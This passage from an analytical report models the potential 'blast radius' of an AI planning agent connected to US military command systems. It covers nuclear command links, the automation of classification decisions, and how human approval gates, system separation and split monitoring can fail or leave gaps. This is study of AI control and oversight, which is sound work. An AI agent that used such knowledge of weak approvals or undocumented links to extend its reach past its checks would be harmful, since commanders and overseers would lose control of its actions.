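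The headquarters' weights show how much the order of connection matters. The nine systems within the planning agent's reach have a total weight of 51. The four heaviest (air defence, air tasking, artillery and the track picture) account for 36, or 71 percent, and the four lightest for 10, or 20 percent. An integration programme that had connected only four of the nine could therefore have exposed most of the possible harm or only a fifth of it.

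Connecting the agent to another system may add little expected harm. Suppose the headquarters gives it access to drone video, which has a weight of 2 and, because nothing checks what the agent reads, a probability of 1. Expected harm rises from 18.3 to 20.3, whereas it would rise to 32.7 if the approval of air plans became routine. Keeping the approving officer attentive therefore prevents about seven times as much expected harm as keeping drone video separate.

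A heavier system would change the comparison. If submarine operations had a weight of 10, connecting them without any check would add 10 points, while connecting them through an approval gate that stopped nine harmful actions in ten would add one. A system with a weight of 1,000 would add 15 points even if a harmful action had only a 1.5 percent chance of succeeding, more than the 14.4 points that the careless approvals add. The argument from separation therefore depends heavily on whether the few systems that could cause a catastrophe are really out of reach.

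### Nuclear command

Nuclear command is the obvious candidate for a system that matters most and has its own networks. The Pentagon calls it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), by Cortino and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes it as the people, equipment and systems that let the President make nuclear decisions and have them carried out. It has over 250 components, including warning satellites, airborne command posts and ordinary secure telephone lines. It must always deliver a presidential launch order and never allow a launch without one.

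The command network's age supports the claim that its systems are separate. Cortino and Murphy note that observers often call the network a "patchwork" because different military organisations added parts over decades. Equipment from the 1980s is unlikely to have a convenient interface for an AI assistant built in 2026.

Yet the officers responsible for NC3 have described it as tied to conventional command. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, told senators in March 2022, of keeping the two apart, "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that" (C4ISRNET, *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control*, 2022). He was pleased that part of the Pentagon's work on connecting conventional forces served nuclear command, because it could provide a backup. General John Hyten, who had set the operational requirements for NC3,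 told Breaking Defense (2020) that this work and NC3 were "intertwined".

Those remarks could describe anything from a shared cable to a shared database. A January 2026 Congressional Research Service primer gives more specific examples. Some missile-warning radars are also used for missile defence, and the hardened AEHF satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. Richard added that some parts of nuclear command have to meet a higher standard. A CSIS brief distinguishes a "thick line", used day to day and in crises, from a "thin line" meant to survive an attack. The thick line probably overlaps more with conventional systems, though the public sources do not settle this.

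A single fault can interrupt both users of a shared satellite, although sharing it does not let one alter the other's messages. An agent that managed satellite links for conventional units might block a nuclear message without being able to read or write one. That would threaten the requirement that orders always get through, but it would not cause an unauthorised launch.

Missile warning has a safeguard that most command systems lack. It uses two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service. If each source independently gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both would do so on the same day once in a million days on average. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas that include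 early-warning sensors. Nothing public suggests that one model interprets both sources. If one did, a single flaw could cause both false alarms, and the one-in-a-million estimate would no longer hold.

Errors can also spread through people. The Pentagon's definition of nuclear situation monitoring, which Cortino and Murphy reproduce, includes assessments from field commanders. A commander whose assessment relies on a false MSS track could carry the error into a discussion about nuclear weapons. The connection is weak, because dozens of people would examine such a report before the President acted on it, but it exists wherever nuclear decision-makers need to know how the conventional war is going.

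Future plans would bring AI closer to launch orders and missiles. In The War Zone's *This is how the military wants AI to help*, a general describes using AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would fire. That would involve AI in delivering the order, though not in writing it. According to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, the Air Force also wants a single AI interface for maintaining its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, whose maintenance data is spread across 60 disconnected systems. An error there could not launch a missile, but it could keep a working one out of service or leave a faulty one on alert.

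In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress has since stated that AI should not compromise the requirement for deliberate human action. No public source describes a route by which an AI in MSS could create or alter a launch order. That is reassuring, but NC3 is so secret that the public probably would not know of such a route. The public evidence that launch orders are separate is stronger than the evidence that warning and communications are. Public evidence does not support the idea that the Pentagon has left targeting for last.

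### Gaps that hide an attacker

Separate systems also limit what defenders can see. Suppose an attacker steals a login on the logistics system, uses it to read personnel records, and then emails an officer who controls air defence, pretending to be a colleague. If a different team watches each system, each team sees one slightly odd event. A team with all the logs would have a better chance of recognising an attack. Joining systems does not guarantee that view. The Army's NGC2 prototype gave every user access to everything and did not log what they accessed.

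Older separate systems often have weaker defences as well. Stanton said the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, which it would never do with a tank or a ship. He said defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but AI can now chain together flaws that seem insignificant on their own. He also said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists, had risen tenfold.

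This weakens the argument that separation limits an AI's reach, because a path in an attack graph needs only a route and a flaw, and a neglected system may contain the flaw. A forgotten remote-maintenance connection can provide the route even if the system has no official interface. Suppose each of the headquarters' 12 systems has a separate team that installs 95 percent of security updates on time. The chance that all 12 are up to date when the next update is due is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. A shared platform would need one team and one update, although a flaw in that platform would expose every system on it.

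Maintenance also affects how well people can predict an agent's actions. Stanton suggested using digital twins, which are software copies of a network, to forecast the indirect effects of an agent before it goes live. A twin can only be as accurate as the record of the network's connections. An undocumented link between two old systems would be missing from the twin, and the agent's designers would learn about it only when something stopped working.

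### Barriers that move

The argument also depends on systems staying separate, but the Pentagon is trying to reduce that separation. The clearest example is the AI classification pilot, which Feinberg ordered on 5 October 2026. Lawrence reported that the department will start a small deployment within six months, using an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions. Specially designated officials have historically made these decisions, which set the initial level of protection for a piece of information.

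The present classification system works badly. An August notice to industry described hundreds of officials using outdated programs, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Feinberg complained in his memo that incorrect classifications were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Some of the barriers that now limit an AI's reach may therefore be clerical mistakes rather than deliberate safeguards, and correcting them would be an improvement in most respects.

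Correcting them would also change the calculation. In the drawing with three hubs, classification kept the AI to four systems. If another AI marks a category of data as less sensitive, that data can move to a network where more systems and agents can use it. An agent whose access was approved in September might be able to read much more by spring, even if no one had changed its account. ACME could also find information that officials had protected too little, which would reduce some agents' reach.

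ACME itself would have a large blast radius. An official who misjudges a category of information affects the documents that rely on that decision. If a single reference contains the same mistake, everyone who consults it repeats the mistake. Having a person check each decision would help, but the checks might become routine, like approving air plans. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use, or whether it had concerns about using them for this work.

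Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence he thought automation could reduce mislabelling and stovepipes, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he worried that an AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that allies with poor cyber security might then receive it. He also noted that adversaries can work out secrets by combining harmless facts. A reviewer who checks 20 facts for release one at a time examines none of the 190 pairs they form.

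War changes the barriers between systems faster than policy does. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* that the Army's network command had transferred network and command services from one theatre to another for the first time before the war. Its commander wanted people elsewhere to keep the network running so that troops in a crisis could concentrate on the crisis. The arrangement could also let a fault at a distant, peaceful base affect troops in combat. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts working beside Transportation Command's operators prototyped dozens of apps during the war. Each new app that reads from one system and writes to another adds an arrow to the graph.

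Slow paperwork has been another barrier. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on the department's networks, and Stanley called these approvals a clear bottleneck at the September conference covered by Defense One. The process, from announcing a need to receiving that authority, could take 18 months. His office is testing AI to speed up approvals. Faster approvals would bring useful tools to troops sooner, and would also shorten the period in which unfinished integration limits an AI.

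### What commanders pay for separation

Stanley told the same conference that the Pentagon's traditional way of working is "the most risky course of action". He was promoting the programmes he runs, but separation does have drawbacks that a measure of blast radius leaves out. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes with possible targets already marked. GAO, which has no such interest, linked data sharing to Central Command's tenfold gain in targeting and warned that if data remains isolated, the United States could fall significantly behind countries that can analyse theirs.

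Keeping systems separate can also lead to deaths. CSIS notes that planners need to know where friendly forces and civilians are before they choose a strike, and MSS shows this information on the same screen as the targets. If it were in another system, a planner might not see that a patrol had moved into the area. Any resulting deaths would not count toward an AI's blast radius, because no AI would have failed.

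The headquarters can compare the two kinds of harm for a particular link. Suppose the planning agent fails on one day in 100. Connecting drone video adds 2 points to the harm from each failure, or 0.02 points a day on average. The link is worth having if live video prevents more harm than that, for example by letting planners notice civilians near a target. An unchecked link to submarine operations, with a weight of 10, would add 0.1 points a day, and an approval gate that worked nine times in ten would reduce this to 0.01. The gate would slow the staff a little, but they would keep most of the link's benefit.

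Because rare disasters are easy to miss in averages, a commander could reasonably refuse to connect an AI to nuclear launch orders whatever the benefit, and accept slower communications. The case for keeping AI separate from weather, supply and most imagery systems is much weaker.

Where separation between systems is worth keeping, it should be a deliberate barrier with an owner, a written reason and a regular test. If the separation is accidental, nobody is responsible for testing it, and an engineer adding a useful interface may remove it without knowing that an agent's approval depended on it. For instance, the headquarters could assign an officer to the one-way link from drone video and have testers try to send data back along it after every software update.

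A hub makes deliberate separation easier in one respect. If every pair of the 12 systems were directly linked, staff would have to find and cut 11 links to isolate the air tasking planner. With a hub, they would have to cut only one, provided the planner had no forgotten older links.
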